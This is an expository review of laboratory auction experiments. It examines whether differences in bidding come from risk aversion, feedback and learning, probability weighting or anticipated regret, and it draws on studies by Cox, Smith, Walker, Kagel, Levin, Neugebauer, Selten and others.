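When two people bid different amounts at an ordinary sale, the most likely reason is that they value the item differently. Laboratory experiments rule out this explanation because the experimenter chooses the valuations.

### How an experimenter sets a valuation

Subjects in these experiments bid for an item that has no use of its own. The experimenter privately gives each subject a number, say $8, and promises to pay the winner that number minus the price. If this subject wins and pays $6, they earn $2. All subjects know the distribution the numbers are drawn from, which is usually uniform. Economists call these numbers induced valuations, following Smith (1976), *Experimental economics*. Smith (1980), *Relevance of Laboratory Experiments to Testing Resource Allocation Theory*, compares them to the value of shares,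 which are valuable only because their holders have a claim on the company's earnings and assets.

If there is no risk, induced valuations give the experimenter almost complete control. Smith takes a buyer who can buy any number of units q at a price p, and to whom the experimenter pays R(q) for them. The buyer maximises U(R(q) − pq), which requires

U′ × (R′(q) − p) = 0.

If a buyer prefers more money to less, U′ is positive and drops out, so all buyers should buy until R′(q) = p, whatever their utility functions. But a first-price auction involves risk, so the utility function does not drop out. The experimenter fixes the valuation and the distribution but does not change the subject's attitude to risk.

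Smith also lists ways the control can fail. Thinking about a bid takes effort, subjects may enjoy winning as they would in a game, and they may care how much others earn. Experimenters therefore try to make payments large relative to the effort, and they keep each subject's earnings private. Neither precaution affects what subjects expect their rivals to bid.

### Testing whether a group bids alike

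In early first-price experiments, bids were significantly above the risk-neutral benchmark in groups of four or more, but not in groups of three. A shared risk-averse utility function could explain the high bids, but only if everyone in a group used the same bid function. Cox and colleagues tested that condition in 1985 by treating each group member's bids as a separate sample and asking whether all the samples could have come from one population.

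In 13 of 23 first-price groups, they rejected the hypothesis that the bidders were homogeneous. They also rejected it in 24 of 28 groups in auctions of several identical units, where each winner pays their own bid. If every group had been homogeneous, a test at the usual 5 per cent level would have rejected only one or two groups in each set. The ten first-price groups that passed may still have contained different kinds of bidder. Sessions in this research often had only 20 or 25 auctions, which makes small differences between people hard to detect.

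Most subjects bid above the benchmark, but by different amounts. The same paper describes two new series of experiments with groups of four, each beginning with ordinary cash auctions. In the first series, all 12 subjects bid above the benchmark on average, and in the second, 10 of 12 did so significantly. A symmetric model with one exponent below 1 would therefore have correctly predicted the direction of the deviations but not how they varied between subjects.

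Average bids can completely hide differences between bidders. Cox, Smith and Walker (1992) made this point in *Theory and Misbehavior of First-Price Auctions*, in reply to John Kagel and Alvin Roth, who had criticised their work using bids pooled across subjects. If some people bid much more than the benchmark and others much less, the pooled bids could match it even though nobody followed it.

### One line per bidder

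*Theory and Individual Behavior of First-Price Auctions* (Cox, Smith and Walker, 1988) reports a larger test, covering 47 experiments. The model that dominated the theoretical literature gives each bidder one parameter, the valuation, and assumes that all bidders share a utility function. The experiments did not support this model. They generally supported the two-parameter model, which gives each bidder a separate exponent and straight line.

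With four bidders, the line has a slope of 0.75 for η = 1 and 0.86 for η = 0.5, so at a valuation of $8 the two bids are about 86 cents apart. Cox and colleagues estimated the slopes without the bids at high valuations, where the lines bend. This removed 5.7 per cent of the bids in one set of four-bidder experiments. Including these bids hardly changed the estimated slopes.

Researchers still use individual slopes from older experiments. In 2025, Bichler and colleagues compared their theoretical results with bid functions fitted to data from Axel Ockenfels and Reinhard Selten. The slopes of those functions were below 0.73, which corresponds to exponents above about 0.37 in the two-bidder formula.

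The 1988 study also found a problem with the two-parameter model. Its lines should all pass through zero, since nobody has a reason to bid for an item that is worth nothing to them, but too many of the estimated lines crossed the axis above or below zero. Throwaway bids, as Cox and colleagues call them, partly explain this. When their valuation was low, a minority of subjects bid zero or close to it, and a few bid their full valuation or more.

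Those bids cost them very little. In a group of four risk-neutral bidders with valuations up to $10, a bidder with a valuation of $2 bids $1.50 and wins with probability 0.2³, or 0.008, for an expected profit of 0.4 cents. A bidder with a valuation of $8 has an expected profit of $1.02.

Cox and colleagues responded by adding two numbers to each bidder's utility. One is a bonus w for the event of winning, and the other is a threshold t, a minimum gain below which winning is not worth the trouble. The utility of winning becomes (v − b + w − t)^η. If the rivals bid fixed fractions of their valuations, the best bid is

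b = (N − 1)(v + w − t)/(N − 1 + η),

or zero if v + w − t is negative. The slope is the same as before, but the line now starts above zero if w is larger than t. If t is larger, the bidder bids zero until the valuation reaches t − w.

To test this, they had subjects bid against computer rivals and either paid the winner a lump sum or charged one. They predicted that the payment would raise the intercept and the charge would lower it, which happened in 35 of 45 cases. But paying a winner an extra 50 cents is the same as raising the valuation by 50 cents, so a bidder who cared only about money would respond in the same way. The test therefore does not show that a private bonus or threshold caused the original intercepts.

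### Dropouts and overbidders in all-pay auctions

In an all-pay auction, risk-neutral bidders should raise their bids smoothly as their valuations rise. Müller and Schotter (2010), in *Workaholics and Dropouts in Organizations*, tested this in a contest where subjects differ in ability and choose how much effort to exert. The contest is equivalent to an all-pay auction in which effort is the bid. If effort costs c per unit, a winner who exerts effort b gains P − cb from a prize P. Dividing by c gives P/c − b, the payoff of a winning bidder who values the prize at P/c and bids b, so a lower effort cost corresponds to a higher valuation.

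Subjects behaved as the theory predicts on average, but not individually. Low-ability subjects exerted little or no effort and high-ability subjects exerted too much, so effort jumped between the two groups instead of following the smooth curve the theory predicts. Müller and Schotter suggest that this is explained by loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more than an equal gain.

The average could hide this. With two bidders and valuations up to 100, a risk-neutral bidder with a valuation of 50 should bid 12.5. If half the subjects with that valuation bid zero and the other half bid 25, the average is also 12.5. Müller and Schotter estimated the point at which each subject switched from underbidding to overbidding. Because subjects switch at different points, averaging their bids also smooths out the jumps.

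Hörisch and Kirchkamp (2008), in *Less fighting than expected*, found the same split in all-pay auctions with two bidders, whereas Müller and Schotter had used groups of four. The split did not appear in a war of attrition, in which the higher bidder wins but both pay the lower bid. Subjects in that format mostly bid less than the benchmark. A "dropout" in an all-pay auction might therefore not drop out under a different payment rule.

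### Are the differences just carelessness?

A large bidding error can cost a bidder little. In the earlier four-bidder auction, a bidder with a valuation of $8 does best by bidding $6, for an expected profit of $1.02, but bidding $6.60 still yields about 95 cents. Glenn Harrison argued in 1989 that the deviations Cox and colleagues had found were statistically significant when measured in bids, but not when measured in forgone profit. If so, people may differ mainly in how inattentive they are.

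Cox and colleagues objected in 1992 that Harrison had used median bids. A median bid seldom wins, so a mistake in it costs the bidder little money. They quote Daniel Friedman's observation that Harrison's method would find the misbehaviour negligible even in a group of four or more who bid at random between zero and their valuations. They also calculated that subjects in one series earned an average of $22.48 per experiment, when they would have earned $48.42 if everyone had bid at the benchmark.

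That comparison exaggerates what any one subject gave up, because most of the lost profit comes from the rivals' higher bids. When two bidders both have η = 0.5, one with a valuation of 80 has an expected profit of 21.3, compared with 32 if both were risk neutral. If this bidder alone switched to the risk-neutral bid, the expected profit would rise only to 24.

Their experiments with larger payments are more convincing. If people overbid out of carelessness, they should do it less when it costs them more. They tripled the cash value of every gain in several experiments, and Smith and Walker later multiplied it by up to 20. Tripling the payments had no significant effect on bids, and the larger increases moved bids slightly, but not significantly, further above the benchmark. Low stakes therefore do not explain the high bids, although random errors around each person's usual bid could still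 have become smaller.

Cox and colleagues also report that 80 per cent of subjects remained stable when they returned for another session with cash payments. More experienced subjects bid somewhat more than inexperienced ones, but the increase was not significant on every measure. The 80 per cent figure is the most direct evidence that differences between bidders last beyond one session, but it is a share of people and does not measure how much of the variation in bids comes from those differences.

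### Feedback changes who overbids

Neugebauer and Selten (2002), in *Individual Behavior of First-Price Sealed-Bid Auctions*, removed nearly every reason for a subject to change their bid. Each of 174 subjects, most of them economics students in Bari, bid in 100 first-price auctions with a valuation of 100 every time. The subjects knew that their rivals were computers whose bids were uniform between 0 and 100, so they didn't have to guess the rivals' utility functions or strategies. A subject should therefore have chosen the CRRA bid for their exponent in the first auction and repeated it in every later auction.

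The three treatments differed only in what subjects learned after each auction. One group learned only whether they had won. A second group always saw the winning bid, as in the experiments of Cox and colleagues, so its members learned the highest rival bid only when they lost. The third group always saw the highest rival bid.

In the first auction, before any feedback, 22 per cent of subjects bid above the benchmark and about three-quarters bid below it. The treatments did not differ significantly. Many subjects seem to have simply picked a round number, as 58 per cent of first bids were multiples of five.

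Over the whole run, 41 per cent of subjects bid above the benchmark on average in the won-or-lost treatment, compared with 75 per cent when they saw the winning bid and 48 per cent when they always saw the highest rival bid. The average exponents calculated from their bids were 1.25, 0.78 and 1.17 respectively. Depending on the feedback after each auction, the same population would therefore look risk-averse, as in the second treatment, or risk-seeking, as in the other two.

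The table gives the number of subjects whose average bid was above the benchmark. Each combination had 10 to 12 subjects.

| Number of bidders | Won or lost only | Winning bid | Highest rival bid always |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| 4 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| 5 | 5 | 11 | 2 |
| 6 | 2 | 10 | 7 |
| 9 | 0 | 8 | 4 |

Feedback made a significant difference to average bids only with five or more bidders. The number of rivals mattered most in the won-or-lost treatment, where the average bid rose only from 70 with three bidders to 81 with nine, while the benchmark rose from 67 to 89. Someone who always bids about 80 therefore overbids against two rivals and underbids against eight, even if their attitude stays the same.

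Feedback also mattered in the market experiment in Neugebauer and Perote's *Bidding 'as if' risk neutral in experimental first price auctions*. Bids fitted the risk-neutral benchmark in their first treatment without information about prices. The estimated bid functions were significantly steeper in all the other treatments.

### A learning rule that looks like risk aversion

Neugebauer and Selten found that subjects changed their bid from one auction to the next 87 per cent of the time, although their valuation never changed. For 103 of the 174 subjects, bids stayed on one side of the subject's own average for significantly longer than expected by chance, which suggests that these bids drifted rather than varying randomly around a fixed level.

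Subjects tended to raise their bid after losing and lower it after winning. Some of this would happen even with random bidding, because a high bid is more likely to win and the next random bid is likely to be lower. Neugebauer and Selten therefore shuffled the order of the rival bids 1,000 times to estimate how often each subject's changes would have fitted the pattern by chance. For 92 per cent of subjects, the real changes fitted it more often than expected by chance.

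Subjects who saw only the winning bid learned from a loss exactly how much more they should have bid, but could not learn from a win how much they could have saved. They raised their bids after 65 per cent of losses and lowered them after 59 per cent of wins. Neugebauer and Selten attribute the overbidding in this treatment to that imbalance. Regret about a missed win is one possible motive.

Even a perfectly balanced rule can produce overbidding. Suppose a subject adds one point to the bid after every loss and takes one off after every win. The bid will hover around the level that wins half the time, where

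(b/100)^(N − 1) = 1/2.

This gives a bid of about 70.7 with three bidders and 91.7 with nine, both above the benchmark. Converting these bids into exponents would give 0.83 and 0.72, although the rule includes no attitude to risk. The actual average exponent for subjects who saw the winning bid was 0.78.

The match is close for only some group sizes, and the rule fails in the won-or-lost treatment. Subjects there could follow it just as easily, yet they bid much less. To fit these bids, Neugebauer and Selten had to give a win 1.74 times the weight of a loss, and they say they cannot explain why.

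They also compared a general version of this idea, called impulse balance theory, with the standard models. It came closest to the average bids of 54 per cent of subjects, against 32 per cent for CRRA and 14 per cent for the risk-neutral benchmark. The comparison somewhat favoured impulse balance theory, because they fitted a separate weight for two of the treatments but gave the CRRA model a single exponent of 0.93 for everyone. A CRRA model with a separate exponent for each subject would match each subject's average bid by construction, but it would still predict constant bids.

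Bidding 100 times with the same valuation may encourage people to experiment more than an ordinary auction would. In a 1994 experiment by Selten and Buchta, which Neugebauer and Selten describe, subjects chose a complete bid function before learning their valuation. They changed it between auctions in 35 per cent of cases, far less often than the Bari subjects changed their bids. The changes again depended on whether the subject had just won or lost, and the functions were usually not straight lines.

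These results make the 80 per cent stability that Cox and colleagues reported harder to interpret. Their subjects normally saw the winning bid, so someone who had learned to bid high under that rule could look as stable on a second visit as someone with a lasting dislike of risk. Testing the same people under different feedback rules would help separate these two explanations. If feedback moved everyone's bids but the same people remained the highest bidders, feedback alone would not explain the differences between them.

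## Does risk aversion explain the differences?

Risk aversion is an attractive explanation because one familiar motive would explain both why people overbid and why overbidding varies from person to person, without changing standard expected-utility theory. Experimenters can also test it. If people overbid because they dislike risk, they should bid less when the risk is removed, bid less in auction formats where caution calls for a lower bid, and make cautious choices outside auctions too.

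### Multiplying and squaring the payments

Tripling every gain, as Cox and colleagues did, is a test of CRRA in particular. Let G(b) be the chance that a bid of b wins. If the experimenter multiplies all gains by a, expected utility becomes

[a(v − b)]^η × G(b) = a^η × (v − b)^η × G(b).

The factor a^η is the same for every bid, so the best bid does not change. Other forms of risk aversion lack this property. Suppose a gain of x dollars gives a bidder utility 1 − e^(−x/2), and three rivals each bid 75 per cent of their own valuations, which lie between $0 and $10. If this bidder's valuation is $8, the best bid is about $6.53 at ordinary stakes and about $7.00 when gains triple. The subjects' bids did not change significantly, which favours CRRA over this alternative. In separate auctions of several units, Cox and colleagues tripled the valuations instead, and average bids tripled too.

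Engel, in *First Price Auctions, Lotteries, And Risk Preferences Across Institutions*, cites two experiments as evidence that bids rise with the stakes by more than CRRA allows. In the first, Smith and Walker's test with larger payments, the increase was not significant. Cox and colleagues object that in the second, by Kagel, Harstad and Levin, the range of valuations mostly widened as the session went on, so subjects may have been reacting to experience rather than to larger stakes.

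The 1985 paper also contains a harder test, in which CRRA bidders should have changed their bids. Winners received an amount proportional to (v − b)² instead of v − b. Utility is then proportional to (v − b)^(2η), as if every bidder's exponent had doubled. In a group of four, someone with η = 0.5 and a valuation of $7 should lower their bid from $6.00 to $5.25.

Eight of the 12 subjects did bid less on average, but the pattern of changes does not fit CRRA. A profit of p cents paid 0.02p² cents, which is less than p when p is below 50 and more than p when it is above 50. Subjects lowered their bids when the potential profit was under 50 cents and tended to raise them when it was over 50 cents, whereas a CRRA bidder would have ignored the 50-cent mark. Cox and colleagues suggest that subjects were trying to earn at least as much as they had under the ordinary rule.

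### The flat-payoff dispute

Harrison's objection, that overbidding costs subjects too little to count as evidence, is most convincing at low valuations. A risk-neutral bidder whose three rivals bid 75 per cent of their valuations might mistakenly bid as though η were 0.5. With a valuation of $4, the bidder would bid $3.43 instead of $3, and expected profit would fall from 6.4 cents to 5.5 cents. With a valuation of $8, the bidder would bid $6.86 instead of $6, and expected profit would fall from $1.02 to 87 cents. Doubling the valuation makes the mistake 16 times as costly, because the profit from winning doubles and the chance of beating three rivals rises eightfold. A line fitted to all of a subject's bids gives the 1-cent mistake as much weight as the 15-cent one.

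Kagel and Roth defended a version of this objection in 1992. They showed that bids deviated proportionally more from the benchmark at low valuations, where subjects had the least to lose.

In a reply published that year, Cox and colleagues objected in part to Harrison's measuring losses in expected utility. Multiplying a utility function by any positive number leaves the preferences it describes unchanged, so the size of a utility loss doesn't show whether the loss is large or small. This is correct, but the objection doesn't apply to losses calculated in cents.

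Their empirical points are stronger. They had rejected risk neutrality using only the winning bids, which mostly come from subjects who have high valuations and therefore the most at stake. Also, in some experiments that Kagel and Roth relied on, a random draw decided which of several auctions counted, so a bid had only one chance in four of affecting pay. Kagel and Roth themselves reported that this procedure made no systematic difference to bidding, although it cut the expected cost of a mistake by three-quarters.

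The low cost of mistakes also doesn't explain why most of them go in the same direction. For the bidder with a valuation of $8, bidding $5.40 costs about 5 cents and bidding $6.60 costs about 7 cents, so careless subjects should underbid at least as often as they overbid. Engel notes that when Goeree, Holt and Palfrey compared several explanations of overbidding, risk aversion fitted the data best.

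### Paying winners in lottery tickets

In theory, experimenters can make subjects' risk attitudes irrelevant by paying them in lottery tickets. In the second series of experiments in the 1985 paper, the winner of an auction received one ticket out of a box of 1,000 for each cent of profit. A subject with a valuation of $8 who won with a bid of $6 held tickets 1 to 200 and then drew a number. If it was one of theirs, they received $7.50. Otherwise they received 25 cents, as did everyone who had lost the auction.

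Expected utility is then

u(0.25) + G(b) × (v − b)/10 × [u(7.50) − u(0.25)].

The bracket is a fixed positive number for any utility function u, so the best bid maximises (v − b) × G(b). A bidder who maximises expected utility should therefore bid like a risk-neutral one, however much they dislike risk.

With tickets, only one of the ten subjects who had significantly overbid for cash bid as if risk-neutral, and only six of the 12 subjects in the series moved towards the benchmark. Cox and colleagues brought eight subjects back for another session, and the result was the same.

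Kagel and Roth concluded that the subjects' overbidding could not be due to risk aversion. Cox and colleagues thought the tickets were the problem, because an auction for tickets is a gamble whose prize is another gamble, and people may maximise expected utility in simple gambles but not in compound ones. In a later experiment with inexperienced subjects, half bid close to the benchmark when bidding for tickets, more than twice the share who did so when bidding for cash. Most of them returned for another session, but they did not stay near the benchmark, and many bid as if they were risk-seeking, which hardly ever happened with cash.

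*A pure variation of risk in private-value auctions* (Kirchkamp, Reiss and Sadrieh, 2008) cites a 1999 study by Selten, Sadrieh and Abbink in which subjects paid in lottery tickets, which are meant to induce risk neutrality, departed further from risk-neutral behaviour than subjects paid in cash. Thomas Rietz had better results in 1991 after training subjects in second-price auctions, but his samples were very small. Because the tickets often fail to induce risk neutrality, the one-in-ten result is weak evidence against risk aversion.

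### Averaging the risk away

Kirchkamp and colleagues reduced the risk more directly. In their first-price experiments, pairs of subjects chose bids for valuations between 50 and 100, and a computer used each pair's bid functions in 50 auctions with new valuations each time. One group earned the profit from one randomly chosen auction, and another earned the profits from all 50. Both groups saw the results of all 50 auctions. For subjects who earned all 50 profits, good and bad luck nearly cancel out, so even a very risk-averse subject should bid close to the risk-neutral benchmark.

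| Valuation | Risk-neutral benchmark | Average bid, 1 auction paid | Average bid, 50 auctions paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 55.0 | 55.1 | 52.6 |
| 80 | 65.0 | 72.0 | 68.2 |
| 100 | 75.0 | 88.5 | 83.0 |

Paying bidders for all 50 auctions removed about 40 per cent of the overbidding, and paying for ten had a similar effect. In second-price auctions, where risk attitude should not matter, the number of paid auctions did not significantly affect bids. This is good evidence that risk aversion causes some overbidding in first-price auctions. But about 60 per cent of the overbidding remained when there was hardly any risk left. At a valuation of 60, bids also fell from the risk-neutral benchmark to below it, which removing risk aversion should never cause.

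Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Katok (2009), in *A Direct Test of Risk Aversion and Regret*, used the same idea and found no such effect. Their 240 subjects each made 100 bids against two computer rivals that bid two-thirds of their valuations, so a risk-neutral subject should have bid two-thirds as well. Some subjects earned the average profit from ten auctions, while others earned the profit from one auction but saw the results of nine more.

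Across four feedback conditions, subjects bid 72.0 per cent of their valuations on average when one auction counted towards their pay and 72.6 per cent when ten did. Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Katok had used the exponents of the one-auction subjects to predict a fall to 69.9 per cent. Each condition had only 20 subjects per payment rule, too few to detect a fall of two or three points reliably, but bids rose slightly in three of the four conditions, and the combined results differ significantly from the prediction. Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Katok attribute the overbidding to regret rather than risk aversion.

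The two experiments started from different levels of overbidding. At a valuation of 100, Kirchkamp's subjects gave up more than half of the profit they could have kept by bidding the benchmark, whereas Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Katok's subjects bid only about five percentage points above the best risk-neutral bid. They also showed every subject the expected profit from a bid before the subject confirmed it. Some subjects may have just tried to raise that number, which would leave little risk aversion for the averaging to remove.

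### A format in which caution lowers bids

In a first-price auction, risk aversion and a simple tendency to bid too much both raise bids. Kagel and Levin (1993), in *Independent Private Value Auctions*, devised the third-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the third-highest bid. In this format, risk aversion lowers bids, while a tendency to bid too much still raises them. No seller uses the format, so subjects cannot have learned a rule of thumb for it elsewhere.

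Here bidders should bid more than their valuations. Raising the bid a little above the valuation matters only if the highest rival bid lies in between. The third-highest bid is then probably below the valuation, so winning is profitable. With valuations uniform from zero, the risk-neutral bid is

b = v(N − 1)/(N − 2).

A bidder with a valuation of $12 bids $16 against four rivals and $13.50 against nine. Winning can bring a loss, because the price is the third-highest bid, which may be above the valuation. A risk-averse bidder gives such losses more weight and so bids less than the formula gives. Kagel and Levin proved this for bidders with utility 1 − e^(−Ax), where a larger A means more risk aversion.

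The table shows the share of bids above the risk-neutral benchmark. In the second-price auction the benchmark is the valuation itself.

| Format | 5 bidders | 10 bidders | Effect of risk aversion on the bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | 78% | 61% | Raises it |
| Second-price | 67% | 58% | None |
| Third-price | 38% | 60% | Lowers it |

With five bidders, the results are consistent with risk aversion in both the first-price and the third-price auction. With ten, most third-price bids deviate from the benchmark in the direction opposite to what risk aversion predicts. Subjects also make mistakes unrelated to risk, such as bidding above their valuations in the second-price auction, which can only hurt them.

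Kagel and Levin think both risk aversion and mistakes affect the bids. The difference between the risk-neutral and the risk-averse bid shrinks as the number of bidders grows. For a valuation of $12 and A = 0.1, it is 64 cents with five bidders and 10 cents with ten. A tendency to bid a dollar too much would hide the 10-cent difference but not always the 64-cent one. To check, they subtracted the average second-price overbid from the third-price bids. With ten bidders, 51 per cent of the adjusted bids were still above the benchmark, so mistakes of that size do not fully explain the result, and risk aversion alone explains it even less well.

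### The same people in other tasks

If an exponent measures a lasting dislike of risk, someone who looks cautious in an auction should also look cautious elsewhere. R. Mark Isaac and Duncan James tested this in *Just Who Are You Calling Risk Averse?* (2000). Their subjects bid in first-price auctions and also completed the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure, or BDM, in which a subject names the lowest price at which they would sell a lottery. The experimenter then draws a price at random, and the subject sells at that price if it is at least the price they named. Subjects do best by naming what the lottery is worth to them, so a risk-averse subject should name a lower price than a risk-neutral one.

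Most subjects looked risk-averse in the auction but not in the BDM task, and those who looked most risk-averse in the auction tended to look least risk-averse in the BDM task. Joyce Berg and colleagues found similar inconsistencies when they added an English auction, according to *The risk elicitation puzzle revisited*, a later review of methods for measuring risk attitudes.

A reversal is more troubling than a weak correlation, but it may have an explanation that does not involve risk. Someone who tends to state high numbers in both tasks will seem risk-averse in a first-price auction and risk-seeking in the BDM task. The BDM task is also a poor measure of risk attitudes. *Payoff variance in preference elicitation with the BDM mechanism* (Palma, Drichoutis and Horlick, 2025) cites "overwhelming empirical evidence" that answers depend on the range of the random price, although under expected-utility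 theory the range should not matter.

Engel compared auctions with the Holt-Laury lottery task, in which subjects make ten choices between a safer lottery that pays $2.00 or $1.60 and a riskier one that pays $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of winning the larger prize in each lottery rises from 10 per cent in the first choice to 100 per cent in the last. A risk-neutral subject switches to the riskier lottery at the fifth choice, and a subject with η = 0.5 switches at the seventh.

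Engel's subjects were consistent between the auctions and the lottery task as a group, but less so individually. Their average exponent was 0.37 in the auctions, and their average switching point in the lottery task implied a value between 0.32 and 0.59. Only seven of the 22 subjects he compared had an auction exponent within the range implied by their own lottery choices. The rank correlation between the two tasks was 0.35, just short of significance at the 10 per cent level. It rose to 0.59 when Engel sorted the auction exponents into the same broad classes as the lottery results. With so few subjects, these results support a positive relationship but give little indication of its strength.

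Larger studies also find a positive relationship. In 1988, W. V. Harlow compared people's overbidding with their choices between gambles, two psychological questionnaires and a blood test, and Cox and colleagues report that all these measures were positively correlated. Füllbrunn, Janssen and Weitzel (2019), in *Risk Aversion and Overbidding in First Price Sealed Bid Auctions*, first measured risk attitudes with a task in which subjects decide how many boxes to collect, knowing that one hides a bomb that destroys their earnings. They then ranked the subjects in each session by risk attitude and divided them in that order into groups of four. Each group stayed together for 50 first-price auctions. Risk aversion and overbidding were significantly related.

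An earlier abstract of that study, *Risk Aversion causes Overbidding in First Price Sealed Bid Auctions* (2015), made the stronger claim in its title and reported that the effect held after controlling for regret. But sorting subjects into groups does not fully justify the word "causes", because cautious subjects may differ from bold ones in other ways that affect bidding, such as how well they judge their chances.

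### Risk aversion or misjudged odds

A risk-neutral bidder who treats the chance of winning as if it were raised to the power 1/η bids exactly like a CRRA bidder, so neither tripling nor squaring the payments can distinguish the two. Paying bidders their average over many auctions can, because a risk-averse bidder should then bid close to the benchmark, while a bidder who underweights the chance of winning should still overbid. Misjudging the chance of winning is therefore one possible explanation for the overbidding that remained in Kirchkamp's experiment.

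Dorsey and Razzolini (2003) and Armantier and Treich (2009) also point to misjudged winning probabilities as a cause of overbidding. Ignorance of the odds cannot fully explain this, because Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Katok showed subjects the exact probability of winning before they confirmed a bid, and they still bid too much. But a person can know that the chance is 60 per cent and still give it too little weight. Psychologists call this probability weighting, and they usually find an inverse S-shape, in which people give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. Raising probabilities to a power above 1, by contrast, reduces every probability between 0 and 1.

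*Separating probability weighting and risk aversion in first-price auctions* (Haruvy, Heinrich and Walker, 2022) reports an experiment that can distinguish inverse-S probability weighting from CRRA, but can't distinguish power weighting from CRRA. Subjects with valuations of up to 500 bid against a computer whose bids were uniform between 100 and a ceiling. Each subject faced a ceiling of 300 and a higher one of 400 or 500. A risk-neutral bidder with accurate probabilities bids halfway between 100 and their valuation, which is never above 300, so raising the ceiling doesn't change their bid.

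A CRRA bidder with η = 0.5 and a valuation of 470 bids about 347 when the ceiling is 500. When the ceiling is 300, they bid 300, because that is already certain to win. A bidder with the same valuation who is risk-neutral about money but has a typical inverse-S probability weighting also bids 300 when the ceiling is 300, because they value certainty so highly. When the ceiling is 500, certainty is too expensive and this bidder overweights small chances of winning, so they bid only about 238. Raising the ceiling from 300 to 500 therefore raises the CRRA bidder's bid and lowers the other bidder's.

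Of the 208 subjects, 43 fitted CRRA and 65 fitted inverse-S weighting, if each was allowed up to two exceptions in six pairs of bids. Of these, 21 fitted both. Another 102 fitted neither theory and did not simply repeat their bids. The most common pattern was to bid less with the low ceiling than with the high one, usually with both bids below 300, as though subjects took the ceiling as a guide to how much to bid. CRRA predicts no change for bids in that range. A profit of 200 points was worth only 20 cents, so Harrison's objection applies with some force. Still, subjects who chose safe lotteries more often in a separate task did bid more, which fits the other evidence that risk attitude plays some part.

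Under either explanation, bidders do not all share a single bid function, but the cause determines which part of the symmetric model is wrong. If one bidder is more risk-averse than another, their utility functions differ. If both are risk-neutral but one underestimates the chance of winning, they have the same utility function and different beliefs. The two causes can also lead to different bids outside the laboratory. A firm that enters 50 similar auctions a year bears little risk overall, so risk aversion alone should hardly raise its bids, while habitually underestimating its chances would raise them all.

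## Regret, spite and the wish to win

Kirchkamp's subjects still overbid when almost no risk was left. Most of the bids in Kagel and Levin's second-price auctions were above the bidder's valuation, which risk aversion does not explain. These bidders may care about something besides their own profit. They may expect to regret a bid once they learn what others bid, dislike seeing a rival profit, or enjoy winning. Economists model each motive as an extra term in the utility function, so people who feel it to different degrees have different utility functions even if they are all risk-neutral.

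### Two kinds of regret

Suppose someone values an item at $1,000, wins a first-price auction with a bid of $900, and then learns that the next bid was $50. A bid of $51 would have been enough. If they had instead lost to a bid of $901, they could have won at a profit by bidding $902. Filiz and Ozbay (2006), in *Auctions with Anticipated Regret*, call the first feeling winner regret and the second loser regret. If both are proportional to the money involved, a winner's utility is

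v − b − γ(b − b₂),

where b₂ is the second-highest bid. The utility of a loser whose valuation is above the winning bid p is

−α(v − p).

A loser who could not have won profitably has nothing to regret, so their utility is zero. The weights γ and α measure how much the bidder minds each mistake.

To find the best bid, let G(b) be the chance that a bid of b wins, and g(b) the rate at which that chance rises with b. Bidding slightly more costs money in every auction the bidder would have won anyway, and winner regret grows with it, so the total cost is proportional to (1 + γ)G(b). The higher bid also wins a few extra auctions. Each of these brings a profit of v − b and spares the bidder a regret of α(v − b). At the best bid, the cost and the gain are equal:

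(1 + γ)G(b) = (1 + α)(v − b)g(b).

For a CRRA bidder the condition is ηG(b) = (v − b)g(b). Regret therefore has exactly the same effect on a first-price bid as a risk exponent of

η = (1 + γ)/(1 + α).

Loser regret alone affects bids in the same way as risk aversion, winner regret alone has the same effect as risk-seeking, and equal amounts of the two cancel out. This holds whatever the rivals do, so researchers cannot tell linear regret from CRRA using first-price bids, and the equilibria for bidders with unequal CRRA exponents also apply to bidders with unequal regret. Linear regret also doesn't shrink when a subject is paid the average of many auctions, so it could account for the overbidding that remained in Kirchkamp's experiment.

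Neither winner regret nor loser regret changes bids in a second-price auction. The winner pays the lowest amount that would have won, and someone who bids their valuation loses only when winning would have meant paying at least that much. The same applies to an English auction. In a Dutch auction, losers see the price at which the item sold, but the winner never learns how much longer they could have waited, so only loser regret can arise.

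Loser regret also raises bids in an all-pay auction. With two bidders and valuations uniform between 0 and 100, it increases the slope of the bid function from v/100 to

[v + α(v − b)]/100.

But a loser in this format may also regret having paid anything at all. Pezanis-Christou and Wu (2018), in *A non-game-theoretic approach to bidding in first-price and all-pay auctions*, include this regret as a separate reason to bid less. Winner regret is another reason to bid less. *Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions with Spillovers* (2021) models it by making the winner value the prize less the further they outbid the rival.

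In *Anticipated Loser Regret in Third Price Auctions*, Filiz-Ozbay and Ozbay (2010) show that loser regret also raises bids above the risk-neutral benchmark in third-price auctions. They say that this agrees with the experimental findings, although it matches Kagel and Levin's results for ten bidders but not for five.

### Do people bid to avoid regret?

If people anticipate regret, their bids should depend on what they expect to learn after the auction. Filiz-Ozbay and Ozbay (2007) tested this with 96 New York University students in groups of four. Each student received a list of ten possible valuations between 0 and 100 and wrote down a bid for each, knowing that only one would count. There was only one auction, so nobody could learn from earlier results. Before bidding, students in one condition were told that they would learn only whether they had won. In the second condition, winners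 would also learn the second-highest bid, and in the third, losers would also learn the winning bid.

| Feedback announced before bidding | Slope of the bid function |
|---|---|
| Won or lost only | 0.79 |
| Second-highest bid, for winners | 0.77 |
| Winning bid, for losers | 0.87 |
| Risk-neutral benchmark | 0.75 |

Students who expected to learn the winning bid if they lost bid significantly more than the others, as loser regret predicts. Expecting to learn the second-highest bid made no significant difference. Filiz and Ozbay estimate α at 1.23 from the slope of 0.87, which means that missing a dollar of profit lowered a bidder's utility more than earning one raised it. A CRRA bidder with η of about 0.45 would bid the same.

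After bidding but before learning the result, the students rated the regret they expected to feel on a scale from 1 to 9. The average was 6.19 for learning that they had missed a win and 2.69 for learning that they had overpaid. In the group expecting to learn the winning bid, the correlation between a student's rating and the α calculated from their bids was 0.33. This is some evidence that people differ in regret and that these differences affect bids, though students who had just bid high may have reported more regret to justify their bids.

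In 2011 Kagel and Levin called the statistical significance of these results "suspect". One concern is that ten bids from one student are not independent observations. Katuščák, Michelucci and Zajíček (2015), in *Does feedback really matter in one-shot first-price auctions?*, reanalysed the original data with an adjustment for this. The difference between the slopes with and without the winning bid was still 0.093, with a p-value of 0.003.

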